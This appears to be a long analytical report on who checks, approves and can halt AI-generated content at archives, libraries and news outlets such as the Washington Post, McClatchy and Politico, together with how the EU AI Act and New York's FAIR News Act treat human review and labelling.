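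Language models tend to produce headings that look right but break the cataloguing rules, so Chan (2026), in *Grounding AI Subject Cataloguing in Standards and Policy*, built a tool that lets a model consult the library's official vocabulary as it works. In *Leave the Judgment to Me*, a cataloguer tested an AI tool that used "Myanmar" where the authorised form was "Burma", an error that a lookup would correct. The tool also proposed as the main subject a topic that the cataloguer had already judged irrelevant. A lookup couldn't fix this, because the topic could be a valid heading and only someone who had examined the book would know it was wrong. The cataloguer suspected that starting from the AI's suggestions would have made the analysis too superficial.

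### Who sets the limit, and who can stop the batch

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) is piloting AI that writes catalogue descriptions and summaries. Reilly (2025), in *AI-Assisted Description and Community Engagement at the National Archives and Records Administration*, lists Anthropic's Claude among the tools NARA tested and says the agency hoped to save time and increase public access. NARA already uses a system that tags 2 million records for visitors to its museum.

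*NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (Shakir, 2025) contains the agency's rules. A governance board with business, technical, policy and compliance members is to set standards for documentation and quality. Staff must review everything the agency's approved AI assistant generates, but it is unclear whether this rule covers the museum tags. NARA says the tags free staff for other priorities. The agency must immediately stop using any system that breaks its risk management rules. Neither the plan nor NARA's list of AI systems gives an acceptable error rate, and the plan doesn't name anyone who could stop a batch that followed the rules but was full of mistakes.

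The Cabinet Office's *Automated Digital Document Review* (2024) is much more specific about a tool that helps the department delete worthless files. The tool, which is simpler than a language model, scores each file by its type and by words and phrases that tend to appear in important or trivial documents. The department's governance body requires that the tool wrongly mark less than 1% of files for deletion. Digital archivists test it on a random sample and adjust the word list if it fails. They need emailed permission from the departmental records officer before deleting anything.

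In tests, the tool made mistakes on less than 0.6% of files, compared with about 1% for human reviewers. The department first used it to delete files in July 2022, removing 1,663,180 of them. If 0.6% of those were mistakes, the department destroyed about 10,000 files it should have kept. If the 0.6% refers to all of the roughly 5 million files reviewed, the number could be about 30,000. The department accepted this risk openly and says the tool is unsuitable for collections where even a small risk of losing historic files is unacceptable.

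The Cabinet Office also says the deletion tool is not meant for sensitivity review, in which somebody checks whether a record contains information too private or dangerous to release. UKRI's *AI for accountability* describes a project on sensitivity review and credits an AI system with reviewing 11 million records in a cycle, against 200,000 a year for a person, but those figures appear to describe the deletion tool.

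In the UK, the government department that created the records is mainly responsible for sensitivity review. The National Archives' *Introduction to the Digital Appraisal, Selection and Sensitivity Review Maturity Assessment Tool* (2025) says each department should know how much risk it is willing to accept and how accurate any AI it uses is, but sets no common error rate. FCDO Services, which reviews the Foreign Office's files, has used AI since 2019 to find relevant passages. Its *Using AI to process digital records* says a human reviewer normally still looks at and clears every document.

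| Programme | Who sets the acceptable error rate | Who checks | Who can halt the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress, AI cataloguing experiments | The library: at most 5% for full automation | Cataloguers | Cataloguers can reject each suggestion; the library decides whether to automate |
| NARA, AI tags and descriptions | The governance board sets quality standards; no published rate | Staff, for the approved AI assistant; no published procedure for the museum tags | The agency, if a system breaks its risk rules; nobody named for inaccurate batches |
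| Cabinet Office, deletion of old files | Departmental governance: below 1% wrongly marked for deletion | Digital archivists, using a random sample | The departmental records officer, by refusing permission |
| UK government, sensitivity review | Each department, through its risk appetite | The department's reviewers or a service such as FCDO Services | The department before transfer; The National Archives can withdraw a record afterwards |

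### Errors that cannot be undone

A cataloguer can correct a wrong subject heading in a minute, but it may take years for anyone to report it, because a researcher who searches under the right heading won't find the record. The Library of Congress also distributes finished records to OCLC, whose shared catalogue other libraries copy from, so a mistake may survive elsewhere after the library has corrected its own version. Still, a temporarily wrong heading may be better than leaving a book out of the catalogue.

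The Cabinet Office's tool erases files permanently, so an appeal against a deletion can only produce an explanation of why the file is gone. *Using AI to manage the digital heap* therefore suggests a stricter limit for valuable records wrongly marked as worthless (perhaps 1%) than for worthless records wrongly kept (perhaps 5%).

Sampling fails when even one error may be too many, as with a dangerous disclosure. Suppose exactly one of 100,000 documents would reveal an informant's name. A perfect checker would have to read 95,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. A checker who notices 80% of such problems would have only an 80% chance after reading all 100,000. An equally good second checker, whose misses were unrelated to the first's, would raise that to 96%. FCDO Services therefore has good reason to have a person clear each document, though a reviewer who relies on the AI to highlight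 sensitive passages may miss those it doesn't highlight.

Reading each document separately may not be enough, because two documents that are harmless alone can reveal a secret together. One of them may be in another department's files. FCDO Services' *Sensitivity reviewing for His Majesty’s (HM) Treasury* notes that the Treasury is often copied into emails from across government.

In the UK, outside scrutiny concentrates on decisions to keep records closed, although wrongly opening them is the more dangerous mistake. Departments that want to keep records closed generally have to go through the Advisory Council on National Records and Archives. But The National Archives tells departments they do not need to involve the council if their review concludes that everything can be open. A department that wrongly clears an entire batch could therefore release it without involving the council, which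 might have questioned its judgement.

After a record has been opened, anyone who notices sensitive information in it can ask The National Archives to withdraw it. Under its *Reclosure Policy*, staff may suspend access while they assess the request. A panel of information-law, records and catalogue specialists, under the deputy chief executive, then decides. Staff don't search for such information, so somebody has to come across it first, and that may be the person it should have been kept from. Withdrawing the record doesn't retrieve copies people have already made. Data protection law restricts how they may use those copies, but it does little to protect a witness whose address is already circulating.

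A wrongful closure is easier to put right, because the record is still there to open. In 2023 and 2024, staff at The National Archives reviewed 481 records to which they had suspended access. They used quick checks instead of full readings, mainly for records such as serious criminal cases that almost certainly contained sensitive material. The National Archives' *Macro-review for reclosure* (2026) reports that they closed 440 of the records in full, without using AI. Several people later requested some of the closed records, and after further research or new evidence, staff could open them in part or in full. Those researchers had lost time, and anyone who gave up after seeing "closed" in the catalogue may have lost more.

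## Newsrooms: when reviewers object and the product is released

In December 2025, The Washington Post began generating a different news podcast for each listener, although its testers had already judged most of the scripts unfit to publish. A newspaper can usually correct a mistake in the place it was published, but this is harder when each listener gets a different podcast.

### A podcast for one listener

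The Washington Post added "Your Personal Podcast" to its mobile app on 10 December 2025. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the software picks about four top stories based on the user's reading and listening history. Two AI hosts take turns summarising them in a casual style, spending less than two minutes on each. Listeners can choose the topics, the hosts and a length of four to eight minutes, and the episode changes during the day as news comes in.

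Bailey Kattleman, the Post's head of product and design, explained to Chappell how the paper makes its AI podcast (*Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, 2025). One language model turns an article into a short script, a second model checks the script for accuracy, and AI voices read it. Kattleman mentioned no human check. The app advises listeners to "verify information" by comparing the podcast with its source articles, which leaves them little reason to use the podcast.

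A human check may have been possible even though nobody could listen to every personalised episode before its release. If the Post reuses one script per article for many listeners, the article's reporter could read it in a couple of minutes, since it would be roughly 300 words long. Reporters at Bergens Tidende check their short versions in much the same way. Offering hosts with different styles would require more scripts per article, but not one for each listener.

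Testers had failed between 68% and 84% of the scripts in the three rounds before the launch. Tani reports that the company told testers to fail doubtful scripts because it wanted the fullest list of problems. That inflated the failure rate, but probably not by enough to excuse it. If each script covered one story and only a tenth of the scripts that failed in the best round were unfit, 6.8% of all scripts in that round would be unfit. At that rate, if unfit scripts were spread randomly across episodes, about a quarter of four-story episodes would contain at least one.

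Tani does not mention a pass mark for the podcast. The Cabinet Office had set its 1% limit before it let software delete any files. Without a limit, a failure rate of 84% can be treated as a long list of things to fix. The Post's internal review concluded that more small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much without adding risk. The product review team still recommended release and proposed to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom. Kattleman and the chief technology officer, Vineet Khosla, announced the release to staff, but Tani does not say who gave the final approval.

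Within 48 hours of the release, people at the Post had found mistakes in the podcasts. Semafor lists mispronunciations, invented quotations, misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. *The Post's A.I. 'Disaster'* (Darcy, 2025) reports that dozens of employees wrote in the newsroom's Slack channel on standards, and that one asked what guardrails existed to ensure accuracy. An editor wrote that if the paper were serious, it would pull the tool immediately. Karen Pensiero, the head of standards, called the errors frustrating. It is unclear whether she could have withdrawn the podcasts herself.

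The Post kept the AI podcast. In February 2026 it laid off more than 300 of its 800 newsroom staff and cancelled Post Reports, its main human-made podcast, which reached almost half a million listeners a month, according to Podnews. Kattleman had said in December that the AI version was not meant to replace traditional podcasts, and nothing shows that it caused the cancellation. In May, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Behind the AI in the Newsroom* (2026) described the Post as still experimenting with personalised AI podcasts, and in June Digiday's *AI podcast experiments march on with Forbes’ new daily audio briefing* found the AI podcast still running in the app. Models improved a great deal in those months, so later episodes may well have contained fewer errors than the first ones.

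### Does a beta improve through use?

The Post defended the release as normal product development. A spokesperson told TheWrap (*Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*) that digital products go through research, design and prototyping, then a beta, and get a full launch only if they succeed with customers. In *Inside The Washington Post's product strategy*, Khosla told Morrissey that people from technology companies don't see getting something slightly wrong as the end of the world, while people in the media often do. He added that he could see both sides.

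The defence is reasonable for much of what the Post needed to learn. A newsroom can't work out alone whether commuters prefer four-minute episodes or eight-minute ones, or whether they will accept two synthetic voices chatting about the budget. If the Post guesses wrong, listeners lose a few minutes and the next version can be better. Mispronounced names are similar, because some listeners will notice them and the fix works in every later episode.

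An invented quotation is much harder to correct. It can damage the person it is attributed to, who never agreed to take part in a beta. Listeners usually can't notice it without reading the article. It is also difficult to get a correction to the people who heard the mistake when each of them heard a different episode that has since changed. The Post might be able to trace who received which script and send them a notice. The union representing its journalists complained to Chappell that the paper corrects errors in its stories but was holding a product to a lower standard.

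A beta also improves only in the respects that somebody measures. Kattleman told Digiday that the team would watch how often listeners came back and how engaged they were. These figures could reveal a dull episode but not a false quotation, which might even make an episode livelier. The team did have an internal scoring system that covered factual accuracy and attribution, and after the launch, staff complaints provided information about accuracy that listeners could not. But staff had already provided such information in three rounds of tests before the launch. The Post could have kept finding errors of this kind in private, without exposing the public to them.

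The release was also larger than the word "beta" suggests. The Post offered the podcast to all registered users of its app, placed it near the top of the screen, and planned to promote it with notifications. It could have tested voices and lengths on a few hundred volunteers, using scripts that reporters had approved.

Forbes was more cautious in May 2026 with an AI-voiced briefing on its three top stories. An executive there told Digiday that her teams had learned from the Post's experience and that a person checks each episode before it goes out. Forbes gave up the personalisation that the Post offered, so everyone hears the same five minutes and one person can check the whole product every day.

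### What McClatchy's reporters could refuse

At McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, the reporters who know a story check the AI's version of it. The company's "content scaling agent", which runs on Anthropic's Claude, turns published stories into new ones. According to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, an editor or reporter imports one or more articles and chooses up to five target audiences and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool cut a Miami Herald story, about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales customers use to weigh themselves, from nearly 1,100 words to a 212-word bulleted list.

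In April 2026 the Sacramento Bee used the tool for a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. According to CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026), the original article's reporters reviewed the new version, as company policy requires, and missed the mistake. The Bee later removed the line without publishing a correction, which CJR calls an apparent breach of McClatchy's policy. Greg Farmer, the executive in charge of local news, replied that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

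In either case, people who knew the material approved a sentence that had to be removed. Their knowledge may have helped less than usual, because an invented fact looks unfamiliar to the reporter who covered the story, while every part of a sentence that combines two real accounts may look familiar. To catch the mistake, the reporter has to check who said what. McClatchy also tells its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". In Lijo's experiment, a similar assurance made an AI reviewer check fewer figures and miss more errors.

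What the reporters could refuse was mainly the use of their names, and only at some papers:

- At the Sacramento Bee, the union contract lets reporters withhold a byline in protest if they do so in advance. In March 2026, 31 of the union's 35 members did this for all stories made with the tool, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Stories then carried the words "produced with AI assistance" and named the staff or a top editor as having edited them.
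- At the Miami Herald, where the contract also gives reporters control over bylines, the label said that AI had produced the story "based on original work by" the reporter.
- At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union, stories credited "reporting by" the original reporters. All seven journalists there asked McClatchy to recognise a union after it began putting their names on AI-written stories, as NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI* reports.

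Reporters at the Charlotte Observer established that they did not have to use the tool, but this did not let them stop the company from rewriting their stories. Kathy Vetter, the chief of staff for local news, told a staff meeting on 17 March that the work belonged to McClatchy. The company would publish the new versions regardless, and would use reporters' names unless they could withdraw them.

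Managers gave several reasons for the tool and the bylines. Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, said that the company needed more stories and that the tool could find new audiences for existing reporting. He also wanted reporters' names on the results to show Google that the stories had some authority. Vetter argued that AI labels undervalued reporters' work, since the tool only reformatted it, faster and more accurately than a person could. The company was responding to a $34 million drop in revenue, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*.

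The unions replied that readers would take a byline to mean the reporter stood behind the text. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice chair of the Bee's union, called the practice a betrayal of the public's trust. She has interviewed victims of sexual assault and did not want to tell such people that she couldn't keep their stories out of a chatbot. Vetter had a point that the reporting was human work and deserved credit, but her argument depends on the rewriting not changing the facts, and it changed facts in the Swalwell story.

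The unions at the Herald, the Bee and the Kansas City Star filed grievances saying that McClatchy had introduced the tool without the notice their contracts require. A similar dispute at Politico went to arbitration. At McClatchy's papers in the Pacific Northwest, the union had spent months bargaining over who must review AI content. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reports that the union wanted human direction and editorial review for anything generative AI created. McClatchy wanted to limit that requirement to content that AI had "substantially" created, and it declined to set a policy on correcting AI errors. The two sides later tentatively agreed to require human involvement when AI content relies substantially on a reporter's work.

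A byline is weak evidence that anyone checked a story, even when everybody accepts the byline. In September 2026 Kaitlin Durbin, a reporter for Cleveland's Plain Dealer, found her name on a story that the paper's website had published while she was on her honeymoon. Tobitt reports that she had neither written nor reviewed it. The site said it had added her byline in error and reassigned the story to a desk that uses AI.

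### Nine minutes a story at Quartz

At the business site Quartz, the difficulty is a lack of time. Waugh counted at least 52 articles published on 8 October 2026 by one AI-assisted writer, on subjects including dog breeds, energy, drug research and the stock market. An eight-hour day without breaks would allow at most 9.2 minutes for each story.

Waugh puts the writer's output at about 20,000 words a day, or roughly 385 words a story. Reading a story once at 240 words a minute takes about a minute and a half. In the rest of the 9.2 minutes available for each story, the writer has to choose the story, get a draft from the AI, compare it with the source, fix it and publish it. For a checker who needs five minutes on average to find an error, Lijo's formula gives a detection rate of 45% after three minutes of checking. Even if the writer spent all 9.2 minutes checking, the rate would be 84%.

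Most of the articles are rewrites of other outlets' work, which makes checking easier because the draft can be compared with the source. That comparison does not catch errors in the source itself, and few people know enough about both drug research and the energy industry to notice them. Using AI does not in itself force anyone to work at this speed. TheWrap mentions an editor at Fortune who produced more than 600 articles with AI in eight months, or three to four per working day, which leaves over two hours for each.

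If no editor reads the Quartz stories before they go out, the writer also checks them and decides whether to publish, so there is no separate reviewer to override. Redbrick, the Canadian software company that bought Quartz in 2025, still largely decides how thoroughly the writer can check the stories, because it accepts fifty a day from one person.

### What each party assumed about the Sun-Times supplement

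The freelance writer Marco Buscaglia put together "Heat Index", a summer supplement for May 2025, in February. It went from him to the syndicator King Features and then to the newspapers. MediaPost's *Newspapers Run AI-Written Book Section That Lists Nonexistent Titles* cites NPR's finding that only five of the fifteen books on the supplement's reading list existed. An article about hammocks also cited journal references that were apparently invented or impossible to verify, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025).

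Buscaglia did not blame anyone who handled the work after him. In a statement quoted by PEN America, he said he normally tries to vet what AI gives him but had missed this content entirely. King Features pointed to its AI policy, but such a policy depends on the freelancer to report a breach, and it would not catch a false title copied from a bad website. The company's statement dealt with Buscaglia's conduct and did not describe any fact-checking by the company.

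The Sun-Times' circulation department licensed the supplement, according to the newspaper's statement in Popverse. Victor Lim, a vice president of the paper's owner, told 404 Media in *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had historically not reviewed inserts from King Features because the supplier was itself part of a newspaper publisher. The Inquirer's newsroom was not involved in the supplement either, though the paper's name was on the cover. Axios points out that the Sun-Times' cover did not indicate that the pages came from outside the paper.

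Buscaglia relied on his usual habits, King Features relied on his honesty, and the Sun-Times relied on King Features. About three months passed between writing and printing, so the pressure of daily news does not explain why the fake books were missed. The Inquirer published the supplement on Thursday 15 May, and the Sun-Times included it the following Sunday. The public discovered the fake books only after that. The Sun-Times' owner then said it would require its own editors to oversee such material, and the Inquirer said it was looking for ways to vet supplements better.

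At the Sun-Times, the circulation department, which was responsible for selling newspapers, could publish the supplement. Similarly, a product team recommended releasing the Post's podcast. The Post's team knew the newsroom's verdict when it made that recommendation, but the circulation department had not received one.

### Business Insider's AI desk

In a month-long pilot, Business Insider published AI-written stories, overseen by human editors, under the byline Business Insider AI News Desk. They included obituaries of chief executives, political briefs and reports on the latest Powerball jackpot. Jamie Heller, the editor-in-chief, told TheWrap that readers would want these stories but that more reporting would not add much value to them.

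This choice of stories makes the editor's job easier. Anyone can compare a jackpot with the lottery's website. An obituary is harder to check, because an editor who doesn't know the company may miss a false claim about why the chief executive left. The arrangement also puts the check close to the decision, since an editor who finds a mistake can presumably fix it without persuading a product team.

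There is very little evidence about errors. Semafor's figure is the one minor correction among fewer than a dozen stories by 11 December 2025. If there were eleven stories, the correction rate was 9%, but a sample that small is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 40%. The figure also excludes any mistakes that nobody noticed.

The site's editors had already missed problems in outside copy. In August 2025 the site removed two personal essays by a supposed freelancer, "Margaux Blanchard", which appeared to be AI-written. It said it could not verify the author's identity and had since strengthened its checks.

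### Which failure was it?

| Case | Who could have recognised an error | Who could publish | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, decision to launch | The testers, who did | Executives, after the product review team's recommendation | Override |
| Washington Post, individual episodes | The reporter who wrote the article | Nobody approved each episode | No competent check |
| McClatchy, Swalwell story | The original reporters | The Bee's editors | Missed error |
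| Quartz | Someone who knew the subject and had time | Apparently the writer | Risk of no competent check |
| Sun-Times supplement | Almost anyone who looked up the titles | The circulation department | No competent check |
| Business Insider pilot | The editors, for simple stories | The same editors | Probably one missed error |

The Quartz entry describes a risk, because high output is not evidence of any particular mistake. The Business Insider entry is a guess based on a single correction. McClatchy also overruled its reporters by continuing to use their work after 31 of them protested, but they were objecting to the practice as a whole. Nobody at the Bee is known to have pointed out the faulty sentence about Swalwell before publication, so a right to block the story would have helped only if someone had first noticed the mistake.

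The Post's first failure led to its second. If Pensiero had been able to veto the launch, she could have acted on the test results. But a veto at launch would not have been enough for a podcast that passed its tests, because it would have produced new scripts every day and somebody would still have had to compare them with the articles.

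## What laws and contracts require, and who answers for errors

No American law required The Washington Post to have anyone check its podcast scripts against the articles behind them. The European Union now has a rule that comes closer to requiring such a check, but it covers only text, and a publisher can add a label instead. In the United States, the strictest requirement so far came from a union contract at Politico.

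### A label or a review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who publishes text meant to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose if an AI system wrote or altered it. They need not disclose this if the text has had either human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean. The rule covers a weather institute's storm warning and an AI summary of a newspaper's own article about a town council, but not novels or most advertising. Cultural developments count if they may be a subject of public debate, so the rule probably covers a museum's account of how it acquired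 a looted bronze but may not cover the label for an obscure portrait miniature. It does not cover a chatbot's reply to a single visitor, because text that only the person who asked can see is not published.

The labelling duty rests on the "deployer", the organisation that decides whether and how to use the AI system. Employees who follow its instructions are not deployers, and neither is an organisation that only distributes other people's AI content. A newspaper remains the deployer when a freelancer runs the tool on its behalf and under its control. But if a European newspaper bought a supplement like the Sun-Times' "Heat Index" from a syndicate that had forbidden its freelancers to use AI, and a freelancer used it anyway, the duty might rest on the freelancer alone. It might not apply to anyone, because a summer reading list may not count as a matter of public interest.

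The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* identify national market surveillance authorities as the main enforcers. Fines under the EU AI Act can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. Each member state decides to what extent its authorities can fine public bodies, which include many museums and archives.

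### Could an editor who doesn't know the subject qualify?

Under the guidelines, human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Because the Act joins the two with "or", a museum can rely on either the curator's knowledge or the department head's authority.

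An editor who knows nothing about miniatures therefore can't carry out human review but may be able to exercise editorial control. The editor would have to exercise that control in practice, and the European Commission includes fact-checking and judging the trustworthiness of sources among the grounds for a decision. Cursory approval, a spelling check, an automated review or the mere existence of an editorial policy doesn't count. However, one of the Commission's examples of sufficient review is an AI-generated public safety warning that a public official has approved, and the Commission doesn't require the official to be an expert on the danger.

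The table applies these definitions to the invented museum, assuming the label concerns a matter of public interest and the museum holds editorial responsibility.

| What happens before publication | Does the label need an AI notice? |
|---|---|
| A digital editor fixes the wording and the department head approves the text because it sounds right | Yes |
| The department head compares the text with the database and reference books, then approves it | Probably not |
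| The curator examines the text and corrects the painter's name | No |
| The curator reports that the painter is wrong and the department head publishes the text unchanged | Arguably not |
| The curator approves the text and a model then rewrites it for the museum's app | Yes, unless a person reviews the new version |
| A second model checks the text and an editor corrects the grammar | Yes |

In the second row, the department head has done honest work but would still name the wrong painter, because the signature is recorded only in the curator's paper file. The exception depends on the effort put into checking, even if the check misses an error. That is reasonable, since no check finds every error, but it means readers can't take a missing AI notice as a sign that someone who knew the subject approved the text.

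The fourth row is more troubling. The curator has the relevant knowledge, examined the substance and checked the facts, so on a literal reading the text has undergone human review. The definition does not require the museum to act on what she finds. A regulator could answer that a review doesn't count if the publisher ignores it, which would better suit the purpose of the exception. But while the guidelines exclude superficial checks and several other ways of missing an error, they don't explicitly cover publishing an error after a reviewer has found it.

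Even institutions that check carefully could lose the exception under the fifth row. Any substantive AI change after the human check removes it, so a museum that automatically shortens or translates approved labels needs somebody to check them again. Archives that check only samples have a similar problem. An expert who examines 300 of 100,000 descriptions may learn a lot about the whole collection, but the archive would struggle to argue that the other 99,700 have had human review. It could instead put a notice on the whole batch, which would be accurate.

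### A review that leaves no record

Institutions can help show that they comply by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues. Commitment 4 lets media companies that are already subject to editorial standards and regulation rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories, which would include most museums and archives, need a policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures that ensure adequate review. They don't have to document the review of any individual text.

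There are good reasons for this. If a small newspaper had to fill in a form for every three-sentence summary, its staff would soon do so without thinking. Records of how reporters checked a story might expose their sources, and Bontcheva and colleagues expressly protect journalistic sources and editorial independence. An entry reading "reviewed" also proves very little, like "ready" in the invented museum example.

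The Commission doesn't accept a policy alone as evidence of review. If a regulator asks whether anybody examined a particular text, an institution that kept no record can offer only its policy and somebody's memory. It may also have a motive to overstate the review. Most of the American museum-goers in the research that NEMO summarised did not want AI-written exhibition text, so a museum may lose some goodwill by labelling its text as AI-generated, and it could avoid the label by claiming that someone had reviewed the text. Recording the checker's name, the date and the sources consulted would take perhaps half a minute and would make a false claim riskier.

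Institutions must publish contact details for whoever holds editorial responsibility, so readers know where to complain. The responsible party can be the publishing company itself, so the institution doesn't have to say who checked the text or whether that person knew the subject.

### The stricter rule for high-risk systems

Other parts of the AI Act require both competence and authority. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26(2) requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A museum that met this standard could not rely on a curator who has no authority or a department head who knows nothing about Anne Harle.

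Even here, "competence" may not mean subject expertise. The Act's preamble specifically mentions an adequate level of AI literacy, so a person trained in a system's weaknesses might satisfy the rule without being an expert on what it writes about. The two kinds of knowledge may overlap a good deal for a system that sorts job applications, but they overlap much less in a museum with collections from forty countries.

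Most published content falls outside these articles because the Act classifies systems by their use, and drafting a label, a catalogue entry or a news article is not on its list of high-risk uses. The list includes hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. Exceptions include systems intended to influence how people vote and tools that help judges research and interpret the law. The legislators' reasoning is easy to follow, since a rejected job applicant loses more than a museum visitor who reads the wrong painter's name. A false accusation in a newspaper can do as much harm as many of the listed uses, but the person it harms can already sue for libel.

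The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The labelling rule for published text kept its original date.

### Politico's tools outside the newsroom

The Politico journalists' union's first contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect people's work or could lead to layoffs. Another clause requires that any use of AI for newsgathering comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight", according to Semafor's *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*. Labeling content as AI-generated can't replace that oversight, but the clause doesn't specify who should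 provide it or what that person must know.

The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries produced coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate for the top of Politico's homepage. Report Builder, which went live in March 2025, let paying subscribers generate policy reports of about 500 words that cited the journalists' work. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025), published before the hearing, gives the union's list of several errors. One live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars. Report Builder produced text stating that Roe v. Wade was still law, three years after the Supreme Court overturned it, and describing lobbying by groups that do not exist, including, according to Semafor, a guild of basket weavers.

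Management did not claim that the reports were accurate. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, testified that he would not publish the faulty ones as articles, partly because the information in them "does not reflect reality". According to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply to Report Builder because it sat "outside the newsroom": product and engineering staff had built it, and editorial staff did not review its output.

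Management's argument has some merit, because subscribers requested the reports much as they might run a search, and nobody expects an editor to approve search results. But the reports carried Politico's brand and cited its reporters. The argument is also circular, because management used the absence of editorial review as a reason the reports didn't need any. If the argument held, a company could avoid its editorial standards by giving a project to its engineers.

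The arbitrator rejected the argument on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that the company had launched both products without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. The summaries had appeared without human editing and outside the normal publishing system, and Politico had not corrected their errors. MediaPost's *AI Fail* had instead described the summary tool as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. If that description is right, the editors had formal authority over text they barely had time to read, which would probably not count as control "in practice" in the EU either.

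The ruling was about these two tools as Politico had used them. In the passage the union quotes, the arbitrator accepted that AI was clearly faster than people but found that it could not yet match their accuracy "in these instances". Newer models would make fewer mistakes than those of 2024, but using one would not have fixed the lack of notice or human involvement.

In May 2026, after months of further negotiation, the company agreed to close Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union had filed its first grievance 21 months earlier, and subscribers could use Report Builder for 14 of those months. The contract eventually stopped both products, which a labelling rule could not have done, but only because a union existed to invoke it. Subscribers who received false reports had no part in the case.

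Other employers are wary of writing such terms into a contract. ProPublica, the investigative news organisation, told the Columbia Journalism Review that explicit guarantees in a multiyear agreement were unwise because it was too soon to know how these tools would develop. This is a fair objection to banning a particular tool, but a weaker one to requiring notice and human oversight, since neither depends on how good the models become.

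### New York: from review to a label

New York's legislators first proposed a review requirement, then dropped it. The first version of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would have required human review, before publication, of any news content that generative AI created in whole or in material part. The reviewer would have been a "human worker" with authority to approve, deny or modify the system's decisions, but would not have needed to know the subject. Unlike in the EU, this review would not have exempted substantially AI-made content from labeling.

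The version that the New York State Legislature passed in 2026 does not require review. It requires news media to conspicuously label content that generative AI has substantially created. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations, and the court can impose penalties of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. This version also drops the job protections and the safeguards for sources, although TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content* still said the bill included them. The bill passed 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to Whittaker's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

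New York's bill, as passed, exempts content eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects human creativity, so this exemption depends on very different work from the EU's. If an expert checks every fact in an AI-generated article, finds them all correct and changes nothing, the article needs no label in the EU. It would probably need one in New York, because no human wrote any of it. An editor who reworked a false article creatively enough might avoid the New York label without checking any facts.

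The New York State Broadcasters Association objects that the bill bases liability on the tools used to create a story, not on whether the story is accurate. A station could be liable for a true report, or for material from a national supplier that it did not know was AI-made. The association also argues that letting the attorney general examine newsrooms for missing labels raises serious First Amendment problems. Supporters can reply that readers are entitled to know how a story was produced even if it is true. But a true story can lose readers because of its label, and the bill gives publishers no way to prevent that by checking more carefully.

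As of early December 2026, no news outlet had reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed or vetoed the FAIR News Act. On 20 November she vetoed a different AI bill, which would have required operators of generative AI platforms to warn users on screen that the output might be inaccurate. Its sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including the two sponsors, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Hochul called the bill an inflexible, one-size-fits-all approach that might conflict with free-speech protections. The FAIR News Act places its duty on news media, not AI companies, but opponents can raise a similar free-speech objection.

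### Who pays for a false statement

None of these rules makes anyone liable for an error itself. A European newspaper can publish a false AI-written article and still comply with Article 50(4), either by labeling the article or by reviewing it carefully first. Under libel law, however, publishers are usually responsible for what they print, regardless of who or what drafted it.

In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel has to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the publisher ignored a checker's email reading "she never said this", that email would be strong evidence. This gives editors a reason to act on written warnings, but also a reason to avoid receiving them. The Supreme Court limited the protection editors could get from avoiding warnings in 1989, in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton*, by treating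 a deliberate effort to avoid the truth as a form of recklessness.

Libel law mainly protects living people and companies. It offers no remedy for Anne Harle, who died two centuries ago and whose work a museum credited to her brother. Nobody has a legal claim over most errors in labels and catalogues, and the consequences depend on whom the institution chooses to blame.

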